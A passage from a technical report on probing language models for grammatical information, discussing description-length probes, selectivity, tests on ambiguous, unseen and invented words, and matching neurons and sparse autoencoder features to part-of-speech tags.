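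The simplest message doesn't use the representations and takes log₂ *K* bits per token, where *K* is the number of tags. In Voita and Titov's main experiment, which has 950,028 training tokens and 45 tags, this comes to about 5.2 million bits. They describe two ways to make the message shorter.

The first, the online code, never sends the probe. Alice and Bob agree in advance on its design and how to train it, and then proceed in stages:

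1. Alice sends the tags for the first 0.1% of the data with the simple code.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the tags sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block of tags. A tag to which the probe gave probability *q* costs −log₂ *q* bits.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with larger and larger blocks until Bob has all the tags.

A probe that learns quickly produces a short message. Suppose Alice is sending the tags of 100 tokens, with three possible tags, and uses the simple code for the first 10, which takes 15.8 bits. If the real tags then take 0.5 bits each for the next 30 tokens and 0.2 bits each for the last 60, the total is about 43 bits. If random labels take 1.4 and 0.6 bits each over the same blocks, the total is about 94 bits. The message for the random labels is more than twice as long, even if a probe trained on all 100 tokens would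 be equally accurate on both tasks.

The second method, the variational code, sends the probe's weights explicitly. Instead of exact values, it uses a probability distribution β over the weights, and Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a default distribution α:

length = KL(β‖α) − average over β of Σ log₂ *p*(tag | representation)

The first term measures how far β is from the default, which gives the number of bits needed to send the probe. Weights that need little precision take few bits. The second term is the number of bits needed to send the tags using that probe. Training minimises the total and removes units that add more bits to the first term than they save in the second.

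Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task, using ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Code lengths are in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Task | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Real | 93.7 | 163 | 173 |
| Embedding | Control | 96.3 | 267 | 302 |
| 1 | Real | 97.5 | 85 | 96 |
| 1 | Control | 91.9 | 470 | 515 |
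| 2 | Real | 97.3 | 103 | 115 |
| 2 | Control | 89.4 | 612 | 717 |

At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, so selectivity was −2.6. Yet the random labels took over 60% more bits to send, because learning them required a larger probe or more examples. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but the real labels had a shorter code in all ten. Code length also ranked ELMo's two contextual layers consistently, while their order by accuracy changed with the random initialization.

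The variational code is direct evidence against the third step of the argument for selectivity. On layer 1, training reduced the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random labels. The probe needed far fewer units for the real task, so its capacity on the control task is a poor guide to how much it memorised on the real one.

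The description length of random labels depends on the representation, just as control accuracy does. It grows from 267 to 470 to 612 kilobits through ELMo's layers, presumably because words become harder to identify. Hewitt and colleagues note that researchers who use description length must still choose a type of probe, but add that it could be combined with conditional probing.

A short code also does not show that a model has analysed the sentence. In a second experiment, on a larger corpus, Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the embedding layer with random ones. The variational code for parts of speech was 483 kilobits at the embedding layer, 273 in the first layer of the random network and 209 in the first trained layer. Randomly mixing neighbouring words thus achieved 77% of the trained layer's reduction, or 62% with the online code. Counting the bits needed to memorise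 labels makes the advantage of training easier to see, but most of the benefit of context here required no training above the word vectors.

### The case of dictionary forms

Li and Subramani trained probes to predict a word's inflection and its lexeme, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walks" and "walked"). Across six languages, selectivity was generally between 40 and 60 points for inflection, but they describe it as close to zero for dictionary forms. They concluded that the high accuracy on dictionary forms in early layers came mostly from "surface correlations" rather than selective lexical structure.

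A simpler explanation is that both tasks consist of recognising a word form and recalling its label. A word form nearly always has the same dictionary form, and in the control task it always has the same random label. Where every dictionary form has only one word form, the real task is almost the same as a control task with different label names, so selectivity should be about zero whatever the model has learned.

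The real task can be easier than the one with random labels only where several word forms share a dictionary form. If a model gives "walks" and "walked" similar vectors, what the probe learns about one helps it label the other, but not when the labels are random. Selectivity should then be higher in languages with more forms per word. To test this, the next table lists the linear probe's results halfway through Qwen2.5-7B and the number of word forms per dictionary form in each language's data.

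| Language | Forms per dictionary form | Accuracy on dictionary forms | Selectivity, dictionary forms | Selectivity, inflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | 84.4 | −0.1 | 38.7 |
| German | 1.3 | 81.1 | 10.4 | 54.6 |
| English | 1.5 | 76.9 | 12.1 | 53.8 |
| French | 1.8 | 80.1 | 14.5 | 53.8 |
| Russian | 2.9 | 83.4 | 21.8 | 67.0 |
| Turkish | 3.1 | 87.8 | 0.3 | 47.2 |

Five of the six languages fit the prediction exactly. Chinese has about one form per dictionary form and a selectivity of almost zero, and Russian has the most forms per dictionary form and the highest selectivity of the five. "Close to zero" is also a loose description of the English results, which are mostly between 5 and 18 points in the contextual layers.

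Turkish does not fit this pattern, because it has the most forms per word but almost no selectivity with a linear probe. The Turkish data set is the smallest of the six, at 20,881 words, and may contain too few examples of related forms. A multi-layer probe on the same layer had a selectivity of 12.8. The linear result is therefore weak evidence that the model fails to group Turkish forms.

The two selectivity scores are also hard to compare because a linear probe has more weights when there are more labels. For English inflection, with eight labels, a probe on Llama-3-8B has about 33,000 weights. For dictionary forms, with up to 7,848 labels, it would need 32 million. Halfway through the network, control accuracy was 49% with the inflection labels and 65% with the dictionary-form labels. The probe could apparently memorise more when it had more labels, which lowers selectivity for dictionary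 forms.

Li and Subramani acknowledge that word frequency and the far larger number of dictionary forms could explain part of the gap. Frequency had the strongest effect in Turkish. In English, the linear probe on BERT-Base averaged 97.1% on singular nouns, which had 3,587 test examples, but 75.9% on superlatives such as "biggest", which had 52. A multi-layer probe raised the figure for superlatives to 93.9%, so the linear probe had failed to extract information that was largely present.

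They also state that rarer categories account for most of the errors. That may be true for dictionary forms but, judging by their figures, it is not true for inflection. Comparatives and superlatives had the highest error rates on BERT-Base, but they account for only about 7% of the linear probe's errors because they are so rare. Singular nouns and basic adjectives such as "big" account for more than half.

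High selectivity for inflection has a similar explanation to low selectivity for dictionary forms. The English data contain 11,720 word forms and only eight inflection labels, so each label covers nearly 1,500 forms on average. If a model groups past-tense forms together, a probe can predict the real labels much better than random ones, even if the model represents "walked" the same way in every sentence. The results are good evidence that models group forms by inflection, but testing whether they also use context would require forms with more than one function, such as "walk" in "to walk" and "they walk", which Li and Subramani did not examine separately.

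## Testing on ambiguous words and on unseen words

Researchers can also leave easy words out of the test, scoring a probe only on ambiguous words or only on words absent from its training data. High accuracy on ambiguous words is evidence that the model represents a word's category in context. If the probe is accurate on unseen words, this shows that it can predict labels without having memorised them, but it may still be using the word's spelling or the category the word usually has.

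Researchers can also replace words with invented ones. A model can't have learned the usual category of a word that doesn't exist, although an ending such as "-ed" may still reveal its category. The table shows whether a probe could find the correct tag from the word alone.

| Test words | From a memorised label | From word-level category | From spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words, with equal numbers of two uses | half the time | half the time | half the time |
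| Words absent from the probe's training data | no | usually | often |
| Invented words | no | no | often |

All three tests leave some familiar neighbouring words in place. A probe that has learned from the treebank that nouns follow "the" can still use that pattern, so an untrained network remains a useful baseline.

### Scoring ambiguous words separately

In the earlier 100-token text, "walk" is the only ambiguous word. If a probe scores 97% overall and makes all three errors on "walk", it gets 17 of the 20 tokens of "walk" right, or 85%, while the majority-tag baseline gets 60%. Testing only on "walk" widens the gap from 5 points to 25 because it leaves out the 80 tokens that both get right. The probe still makes 62.5% fewer errors than the baseline, since all the baseline's errors are on "walk" too.

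A separate score for "walk", the only word that requires the sentence, adds information when the probe also makes errors on other words. If all three of its errors are on "dog", it scores 100% on "walk". If two are on "dog", it scores 95%, and if none are, it scores 85%. Probes with the same overall accuracy can therefore differ by 15 points on "walk".

Researchers reported such scores for taggers long before probing existed. *A Flexible POS tagger Using an Automatically Acquired Language Model*, from 1997, gives accuracy on all words and on ambiguous words for several versions of a tagger on Wall Street Journal text. The weakest version scored 95.06% overall and 86.41% on ambiguous words, and the best scored 97.45% and 92.98%. These figures imply that about 36% of the tokens were ambiguous and that the tagger made practically no errors on the rest. The best version therefore improved on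 the weakest by only 2.4 points overall but by 6.6 points on ambiguous words.

For a probe, the procedure is:

1. List the word types that occur with two or more tags in the corpus.
2. Set a minimum for the second tag and drop the types that fall below it.
3. Score the probe on the test tokens of the remaining types.
4. Score the majority-tag baseline, and a probe on the embedding layer, on exactly the same tokens.
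5. Balance the uses of each word, either by drawing equal numbers of each use or by averaging the accuracy on each.

Conditional probing tests for much the same information without discarding any tokens. A separate score for ambiguous or unseen words is easier to interpret, but it depends heavily on how researchers choose those words.

### False ambiguity

A single annotation error is enough to put a word on the list in step 1. Manning gives an example from the Penn Treebank, where annotators tagged "newsweekly" as an adverb in "the largest newsweekly". A minimum count for the second tag removes isolated mistakes, but it works less well for common words. The documentation for early releases of the treebank gives an estimated tagging error rate of about 3%. At that rate, a word with 1,000 occurrences would have about 30 wrong tags, and a minimum count of ten might not exclude it.

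Requiring the second tag to cover, say, 5% of a word's uses would exclude most such cases, but also some genuine ambiguity. In the Brown Corpus, for example, "time" is a verb in only 16 of its 1,917 noun and verb uses. Researchers can check how much the threshold matters by reporting results for two or three values.

Balancing the uses makes annotation errors more harmful. Suppose a word is always a noun, but annotators mistakenly tagged 2 of its 200 occurrences as verbs. A probe that correctly calls every occurrence a noun scores 100% on the 198 tagged as nouns and 0% on the 2 tagged as verbs, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. The majority-tag baseline gets the same score. Without balancing, the two errors would lower the probe's accuracy by only one percentage point.

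Some genuinely ambiguous words also have tags that nobody could predict from the sentence. According to the 1997 tagging study, the treebank labels participles before nouns, such as "requested" in "the requested information", sometimes as verbs and sometimes as adjectives, with no difference in structure. Another example, from Manning, is "They set up absurd situations", where only the surrounding text shows whether "set" is present or past. These cases are a larger share of ambiguous tokens than of all tokens, where they are rare, so the highest attainable score is further below 100% on ambiguous words than on all words.

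### Common words and unusual uses

Ambiguous word types are on average several times as common as unambiguous ones, so a few very common words can make up most of the ambiguous tokens. A high score might then mean that the probe handles "that" and "so", which it has seen thousands of times in training, and show little about how it handles nouns and verbs. Capping the number of test tokens per word type, or averaging over types, reduces this problem. Common words also give a probe the most opportunity to memorise which tag goes with which neighbouring word.

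A tagger that always picked a word's less common tag would score 100% on a test containing only uses in which the word doesn't have its usual tag, without using the rest of the sentence. A high score on such a test is therefore not enough to show that a tagger uses context, even though the majority-tag baseline scores 0% by construction. The table compares three taggers on the 12 noun uses and 8 verb uses of "walk".

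| Tagger | Noun uses correct | Verb uses correct | All uses | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the usual tag | 12 of 12 | 0 of 8 | 60% | 50% |
| Always the less common tag | 0 of 12 | 8 of 8 | 40% | 50% |
| Probe with three errors, all on verbs | 12 of 12 | 5 of 8 | 85% | 81% |

Both taggers that ignore the sentence have a balanced accuracy of 50%, and only the probe does better. Reporting accuracy separately for each use also shows whether the probe is biased towards the usual tag. This bias can come from the language model as well as from the probe's training. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) built artificial homonyms from pairs of real words and placed them in sentences that left the meaning open. The homonyms' vectors were more similar to those of the more frequent word in each pair. That experiment concerned word meanings, but a model's vector for "walk" might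 be biased towards the noun in the same way when the sentence gives few clues.

### Results for words with two categories

The study by Houghton and colleagues is directly relevant to this kind of test because it used only words that occur in two categories. Their breakdown of the variation among vectors includes a category part, which is the general difference between nouns and verbs, and a pairing part, which is any further difference between the noun and verb uses of a particular word, such as "walk".

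Leaving aside the effect of context, the word accounted for 66% to 85% of the variation, the category for 4% to 8%, and the pairing of word and category for 10% to 25%, depending on the model. So more of the difference between a word's two uses was specific to that word than common to all words. A probe trained on both uses of "walk" can learn that specific difference, so its success on "walk" in new sentences does not necessarily mean it has found a general noun–verb distinction. Training the probe on some ambiguous words and testing it on others would show whether it has, because the test words would be both ambiguous and unseen.

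Two findings suggest that such a test could succeed. In the deepest layer, removing the general category direction from the vectors left more than 99% of the word part intact, so the models encode the category and the word almost independently. Grammatical roles were also less tied to particular words than parts of speech were. For roles, the general part (5% to 10%) was about as large as the part specific to each word (5% to 9%).

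Most published accuracy figures for ambiguous words come from taggers. In *A Test Collection for Part-of-Speech Tagging and Word Sense Disambiguation*, Krovetz (2026) tested taggers on words such as "train", "novel" and "lean", which have clearly different meanings in different categories. Two older taggers, Stanford and TnT, were right 68% of the time, and a recent transformer from the spaCy software library was right 92% of the time. The older taggers mostly confused nouns with verbs, while spaCy's errors more often involved nouns and adjectives. Putting the text in capitals roughly doubled every tagger's error rate, so even the best tagger depended partly on capitalization.

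*A Challenge Set and Methods for Noun-Verb Ambiguity* (Elkahky, Webster and colleagues, 2018) presents an earlier and much larger collection, with over 30,000 natural examples, but it covers only words that could be either a noun or a verb. Taggers whose scores on Wall Street Journal text were within one point of each other ranged from 57% to 75% on these examples. Taggers with nearly equal overall accuracy can therefore differ widely on ambiguous words, and the same could be true of probes. The best tagger improved to 89% with contextual word vectors and extra training examples of the same kind, though much of that improvement may have come from the extra examples rather than the vectors.

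### Training on usual tags and testing on the rest

A probe trained on "walk" as both noun and verb can learn how the model represents each use. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, made the test stricter by removing the unusual uses from the training data. They called a token easy if its tag was the most frequent one for that word type in the training data, and hard otherwise. They trained one probe on easy tokens only and another on all tokens, and tested both on hard tokens.

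The experiment used BERT, a probe with 64 hidden units, and 1,000 sentences each for training and testing. Depending on the layer, the probe trained on all tokens scored 11 to 35 points lower on hard tokens than on the full test set. The probe trained only on easy tokens scored 23 to 42 points below that same full-test-set accuracy. Accuracy was lowest in the early layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that probes on these layers rely heavily on information about particular word forms, while probes on later layers use more general information.

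The hard set probably includes both words that never occurred in the training sentences and words used with a tag other than their most frequent one. Unseen words count as hard under the definition above because they have no most frequent tag. A probe on the embedding layer should get almost none of the unusual uses right, yet with all the training data, no layer's accuracy was more than 35 points lower on hard tokens than on the full test set. This suggests that unseen words made up much of the hard set. Separate figures for unseen words and unusual uses would show how well the later layers encode category in context.

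A probe trained only on easy tokens can also fit its data without using context, because each word type has a single tag there and a lookup table would fit perfectly. If the probe then fails on hard tokens, it may have memorised each word's tag even though the representation also encodes the category in context. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that a negative result doesn't mean the information is missing, but they prefer the stricter test because they consider false positives the bigger problem in probing. Success is more informative than failure, since a probe that correctly tags "walk" as a verb after seeing it only as a noun must have overridden the label it memorised.

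For dependency labels, they measured difficulty by the distance between the linked words. They trained a probe only on links between adjacent words and tested it on words more than four positions apart. Its accuracy was at most 46% in any layer. Adding links between words two positions apart to the training data raised the maximum to 62%, and training on all links raised it to 85%. A few simple relations account for most links between neighbouring words, so the low accuracy may come partly from labels the probe had hardly seen in training.

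### Splits that share no words

Researchers can rule out memorised labels completely by using different word types in the probe's training and test data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, the April 2026 study of character counting, did this for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The task was to count how many times a letter occurs in a word, with prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is".

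For each letter, the researchers grouped words from Wiktionary by how often the letter occurred and sampled up to 1,000 words from each group. They used 70% of the words for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Linear probes on the vector of a word's last subword were over 80% accurate in most layers, although the accuracy of the smaller models' own answers was close to the 33% expected from random guessing. In a further test, the researchers split the data by subword, and the probes predicted how often the letter occurred in each subword. Probe accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B exceeded 90% in the first layers.

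The researchers used no control tasks, because memorising a label for "apple" doesn't help a probe if "apple" never appears in the test set. They add that a subword's number in the vocabulary doesn't indicate its letters, and that their linear probes have little capacity to memorise.

The argument is sound for exact recall of whole words, but different words can share subwords. If a probe reads the vector for "ness" at the end of many training words, it can learn that this ending contains two s's and use that for unseen words. Related forms cause a similar problem. "Apple" and "apples" contain the same number of p's and probably have similar vectors, so a probe that has memorised the answer for one may also get the other right. The test with separate subwords avoids the first problem, and keeping all forms of a dictionary word in the same set would avoid much of the second.

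The argument also applies only partly to grammar. The number of p's in "apple" never changes, so these probes were meant to find a property that is fixed for each word. With parts of speech, the same split would stop a probe from succeeding by memorising each word's label, but the probe could still succeed by detecting a word's general category without using its context.

### Unseen words in ordinary text

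Keeping the training and test words separate is harder when the probe needs natural sentences. Rosa, Musil and Mareček (2020), in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, point out that any two sets of sentences share many words. Testing only on words that happen to be missing from the training set gives a biased sample, because such words are rare. Comparing the probe's results on these words with its results on words seen in training then mixes the effect of memorising with the effect of word frequency.

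One solution is to divide the vocabulary rather than the sentences. Rosa and colleagues attribute this method to a 2018 study of translation networks. The probe trains only on tokens from one half of the vocabulary and is scored on tokens from the other half, while the model still processes complete sentences. This keeps more of the common words. Rosa and colleagues worry that the training vectors also contain information about neighbouring words, some of which belong to the half that is supposed to be unseen.

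Their own method makes seen and unseen words comparable instead:

1. Split the training sentences at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Train the probe on A only.
3. In the test sentences, find the words that occurred in A but not in B (seen) and those that occurred in B but not in A (unseen).
4. Compare the probe's accuracy on the two groups, and repeat with new random halves.

Words are assigned to the groups at random, so the groups have similar word frequencies on average. Any consistent gap in accuracy should therefore come from memorising.

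Rosa and colleagues applied this to a transformer that translates Czech into English, with ten random splits for each setting. They probed for parts of speech with either a linear probe or one with 512 hidden units. The table gives accuracy in per cent for their smallest and largest training sets.

| Representation | Probe | 50 sentences: seen | 50 sentences: unseen | 30,000 sentences: seen | 30,000 sentences: unseen |
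|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | Linear | 98.5 | 74.3 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Embedding layer | One hidden layer | 98.5 | 76.6 | 98.4 | 94.2 |
| Final layer | Linear | 90.5 | 87.3 | 95.8 | 95.9 |
| Final layer | One hidden layer | 97.7 | 93.3 | 97.7 | 96.1 |

The probes memorised much more from the embedding layer, where the accuracy gap between seen and unseen words reached 24 points, than from the final layer, where it never exceeded 5. The linear probe on the final layer had no gap with 30,000 sentences. With the same data, the larger probe was 1.6 points less accurate on unseen words, making about 70% more errors.

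More training data reduced the gap between seen and unseen words. At the embedding layer, the linear probe's accuracy on seen words fell from 98.5% to 93.5%, presumably because it had too few weights to store labels for so many words. Hewitt and Liang found that less training data makes part-of-speech probes more selective, but their measure treats unseen words differently. With little data, many test words are missing from the training set, which lowers accuracy on random labels and raises selectivity. Rosa and colleagues' gap shows how much the probe relied on memorization for words that were in the training set.

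High accuracy on unseen words is also little evidence that a representation encodes context. With the most data, the larger probe reached 94.2% on unseen words at the embedding layer, which has no access to the sentence, and 96.1% at the final layer. This translation model also worked with whole words instead of subwords, so it had no direct access to word endings. Most of the accuracy on unseen words must therefore have come from information about category in the word embeddings.

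The method tests mainly rare words. A word that occurs in *n* training sentences has a chance of about (1/2)ⁿ of appearing only in half B and so counting as unseen. That is 50% for a word in one sentence, 3% for a word in five and 0.1% for a word in ten. Common words, which make up most of any text, are almost never tested. Rosa and colleagues defend this focus because, they argue, a network can treat common words as special cases but has to generalise about rare ones. But they regard the lack of common nouns and verbs as a shortcoming.

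### Sentences of invented words

Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested whether probes can find the structure of a sentence when most of its content words mean nothing. They took the test sentences from an English Universal Dependencies treebank and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words wherever they had one with a matching tag. "The dog chases the cats" might become "The glonk strabes the plims". Function words such as "the" and regular endings stayed the same, so each new sentence kept the original's structure.

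The invented words came from a database of pronounceable one-syllable English non-words, after filtering and manual checks. Adding endings brought the total to 1,361 different forms and 2,377 combinations of form and tag, because many forms could have more than one tag. For example, a form ending in "-s" can be a plural noun or a present-tense verb.

Maudslay and Cotterell trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Both probes had to reconstruct the links between words, but not the links' labels or directions. The structural probe predicts how many links separate each pair of words, and its score is the correlation between predicted and true distances. The perceptron probe learns distances from which an algorithm can build the correct tree, and its score is the percentage of links it finds.

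All the probes did worse on the invented words. With the perceptron probe, scores fell by 15.4 points on average, but all three models still beat the baselines. The probe on BERT scored 20.4 points higher than one that received only fastText vectors and each word's position.

The structural probe gave less favourable results. Its simplest baselines ignore the words, so their scores are the same on both sets of sentences. One of them predicts the most typical tree for each sentence length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 (53%), and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017 (77%). GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly less than the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

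Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes had partly relied on meaning to find the structure. But the results do not separate meaning from word-level category. Replacing "dog" with "glonk" removes both the information that dogs can chase things and the information that "dog" is usually a noun. Replacing nouns with other real nouns at random, for example, would help to distinguish the two, because it would change only the meaning and keep the category.

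A more basic objection is that such sentences are unlike anything the models were trained on. A model has to build an invented word's vector from subwords it has rarely or never seen together, so the vector may be poor for reasons unrelated to syntax. Much smaller changes can also affect language models. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) reworded test questions without changing their meaning and found that large language models did worse on the reworded versions. They link the losses to differences in wording between the test and the training data.

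The probes had never encountered invented words either. Maudslay and Cotterell accept that the lower scores may reflect a weakness of the probes, so they make no claim about how much syntax the models know. They recommend training probes on invented words as well, but did not have enough of them to do so. Such training would help the probes adapt, but the language models would still be processing unfamiliar text.

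The objection applies mainly to low scores. BERT's lead of 20.4 points on unfamiliar material is fairly strong evidence that its vectors contain structural information independent of knowing the words. The task is still much simpler than full syntactic analysis because it leaves out the direction and label of each link. A five-word sentence has 125 possible trees without directions or labels, but over a billion with directions and 36 labels.

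Researchers could use the same sentences to test part-of-speech probes, because each invented word keeps the tag of the word it replaced. Forms such as "plims" would be the most informative, because the ending fits both a noun and a verb and the word has no usual category for the probe to rely on.

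## Matching single neurons and sparse features to tags

A probe reads a model's whole representation of a token. Researchers also look for single units that respond to a grammatical category, such as a neuron that fires only on prepositions. A neuron is one of the numbers a network computes inside a layer, and it fires on a token when its value is high.

Because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, many researchers now study sparse features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to convert each representation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, then rebuild the representation from that list. Each position in the list is a feature, which fires on the tokens where its number is above zero. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable property, such as a topic, a word or a part of speech.

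### Precision and recall of a unit

To test whether a unit responds to prepositions, researchers compare the tokens on which it fires with the tokens tagged as prepositions:

precision = tokens with the tag on which the unit fires / all tokens on which it fires

recall = tokens with the tag on which the unit fires / all tokens with the tag

Suppose "of" and "in" are always prepositions in a text and make up 45% of its preposition tokens. The table compares a unit that fires only on these two words with one that fires on all the other prepositions.

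| Unit fires on | Proposed label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "of" and "in" | preposition | 100% | 45% | 62% |
| "of" and "in" | the words "of" and "in" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| all prepositions except "of" and "in" | preposition | 100% | 55% | 71% |

A common way to label a unit is to read the passages on which it fires most strongly. For the first unit, all of these passages would contain a preposition at the right place, so "preposition" would look like a perfect label. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that this method measures only what this report calls precision. They call it recall because they treat the label as a prediction of when the unit fires. In their example, a unit fires on pictures of dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect precision but is too broad, while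 "dog" has perfect recall but is too narrow.

They then tested 18 measures by removing half the correct labels or adding wrong ones. Only five, including F1, reliably gave worse scores in both cases. But even a good measure can only rank the labels that researchers try. If nobody tries "of" and "in" as labels, "preposition" may rank first with an F1 of 62%.

### The word list as a rival hypothesis

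Researchers can therefore treat a list of words as a competing explanation of when the unit fires:

1. Run the model on annotated text and record the tokens on which the unit fires.
2. In one half of the text, find the words on which it usually fires.
3. In the other half, calculate F1 for this word list and for the tag.
4. Compare the unit's response to ambiguous words in their different uses.
5. Check rare members of the category, such as "amid".

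Using separate halves matters because a long enough list can fit any unit on the text it came from. The last two steps matter most for small categories. A complete list of English prepositions would score almost as well as the tag, since most prepositions are rarely used as any other part of speech.

| Token | Unit for "of" and "in" | Unit for word-level category | Unit for in-context category |
|---|---|---|---|
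| "of" in "a cup of tea" | fires | fires | fires |
| "amid" in "amid the noise" | silent | fires | fires |
| "after" in "after lunch" | silent | fires | fires |
| "after" in "after we ate" | silent | fires | silent |

The example assumes that "after" is usually a preposition. It also requires Universal Dependencies tags, which distinguish its two uses.

A statistical link between a unit and a category does not replace this test. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons in Llama-3-8B that help the model predict nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. They gave the model unfinished sentences and counted how often each neuron was among the main contributors to a next word of each category. A chi-squared test compared these counts (*O*) with the counts expected from the categories' overall shares (*E*):

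χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

Suppose nouns make up 50% of the next words and the other three categories make up 30%, 10% and 10%. If a neuron contributes 40 times, always to the noun "time", the expected counts are 20, 12, 4 and 4, so χ² is 40. That is well above the 7.8 needed to pass at the 5% level that Saki Norouzi and colleagues used. A neuron for a single common noun can therefore pass as easily as one for nouns in general.

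Low recall, however, does not prove that a feature responds only to a word list. *A is for Absorption*, a 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders, describes a feature that fires on words starting with "s" but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" fires instead and also carries the first-letter information. Training encourages this because it rewards the autoencoder for using fewer features at a time. The unit in the last row of the first table could be a preposition feature that has lost "of" and "in" this way. Its recall is only ten points higher than that of the two-word unit, so researchers need to check which words a feature misses to tell the two cases apart.

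How often absorption happens depends on the autoencoder. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that it affected 22% to 32% of tokens in first-letter tests when the autoencoder had about 65,000 features and 20 to 40 were active at once. With 160 or more active features, the rate was at most 2.4% in autoencoders of the same type.

### How many units respond to single words

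In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared neurons with both single words and parts of speech. They focused on neurons that fired on the same text in five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points. Neurons for single words were the most common type, but some responded to grammatical categories.

Estimates for sparse features vary widely. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimated that 35% to 45% of the features in one set of autoencoders for GPT-2 mainly reconstruct common single tokens. They attribute this to how often common words appear in the autoencoder's training text, which makes reconstructing their vectors accurately the easiest way to reduce total error.

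Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy resembles conditional probing. They added a table that supplies a fixed vector for each token, so the features only have to account for what the token alone does not predict. In the autoencoders with this table, fewer than 5% of features fired strongly on any single token presented without context. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 features from each of several autoencoders without knowing which autoencoder the features came from. On a scale from 1 (single words) to 5 (deep meaning), the average rating rose from 1.1 to 2.9 for one design and from 1.7 to 3.0 for another, though the samples were small.

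Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used a much stricter definition. One complete word had to account for at least 60% of a feature's 20 strongest activations, and the second-strongest activation had to be at least 30% below the strongest. In GPT-2 Small, 364 features qualified, 91% of them in the first layer. They report this total as 1.48% of the number of features in one layer, but it is 0.12% of the features in all twelve layers. When the word did not have to be complete, 4,227 features qualified.

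A feature that fired equally on "of" and "in" would not count as a single-word feature, because neither word would reach 60%. The small number of single-word features therefore doesn't show that the others represent categories.

Heap and colleagues used a more gradual measure, the entropy of a feature's activation across the different tokens in the passages where it fires most strongly. A feature whose activation is split equally between "of" and "in" has an entropy of one bit, and one split equally among 32 prepositions has five bits. In trained Pythia models, entropy increased from layer to layer, whereas features from randomly initialised models stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. Later layers are therefore a better place to look for categories. But a feature that fires on every word that is usually a noun, regardless of the sentence, would also have high entropy.

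### Inserting words and changing their use

A more direct test is to insert words that strongly activate a feature into new text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. They inserted a few of each feature's strongly activating words or short phrases into text without any reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and data.

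The range includes small effects. In the paper's main results, 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect. Ma and colleagues then had a language model look for counterexamples for 248 features that had passed the insertion test. For each feature, the model found ordinary text that activated it and reworded reasoning that did not activate it.

They also give a mathematical argument for why sparse training may favour words. A recurring word adds nearly the same direction to the representation each time, so one feature can capture it. Reasoning varies so much in its wording that it spreads over many small components, which the penalty on active features tends to remove. The penalty may affect parts of speech less, since a category such as "noun" could have a stable direction.

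To test for parts of speech, researchers would need to keep the word and change its use, because inserting "of" also inserts a preposition. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) did this for meanings in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space", with the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest. They checked whether the same feature fired most strongly on the word in both sentences.

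In GPT-2 Small, different meanings of a word more often activated different features from about the sixth of twelve layers onwards. Features that fired at random would also differ between the sentences, so the test must also check that uses with the same meaning share a feature. A version for parts of speech would compare noun and verb uses of "walk". It should look beyond the strongest feature, which might identify the word rather than its part of speech.

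### Parts of speech in Llama-3-8B

Bondielli and colleagues studied all 17 Universal Dependencies tags in GUM, an English treebank of about 252,000 tokens from many kinds of text. They used an existing sparse autoencoder to convert each 4,096-number representation at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B into 131,072 features.

For each tag, they trained a linear probe to separate its tokens from all others and ranked the features by their weight in the probe. They then added features in that order until 95% of the tag's tokens activated at least one of them. This sets a target for recall but not for precision. The table gives several groups' recall on new text and their sizes, which are calculated from the paper's percentages.

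| Tag | Features in the group | Recall on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction | 4 | 97.6% |
| Determiner | 11 | 97.7% |
| Preposition | 16 | 98.1% |
| Noun | 34 | 94.9% |
| Verb | 52 | 95.2% |
| Adjective | 81 | 94.4% |

Bondielli and colleagues interpret group size mainly as a measure of how many word forms a category has. A category with only a few forms needs only a few features, even if each feature responds to one form. In their test sentences where the determiner was always "the", the determiner features behaved the same way every time. They therefore reject the interpretation that the small groups for conjunctions and determiners show that the model has especially clear categories for them.

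That cannot be the whole explanation, because the preposition group shrank from 71 features at layer 2 to 16 at layer 30, although the words were the same. The noun group is also too small to be a word list, since 34 words could not cover 95% of the more than 29,000 noun tokens in GUM's training text. At least some noun features must respond to many different words.

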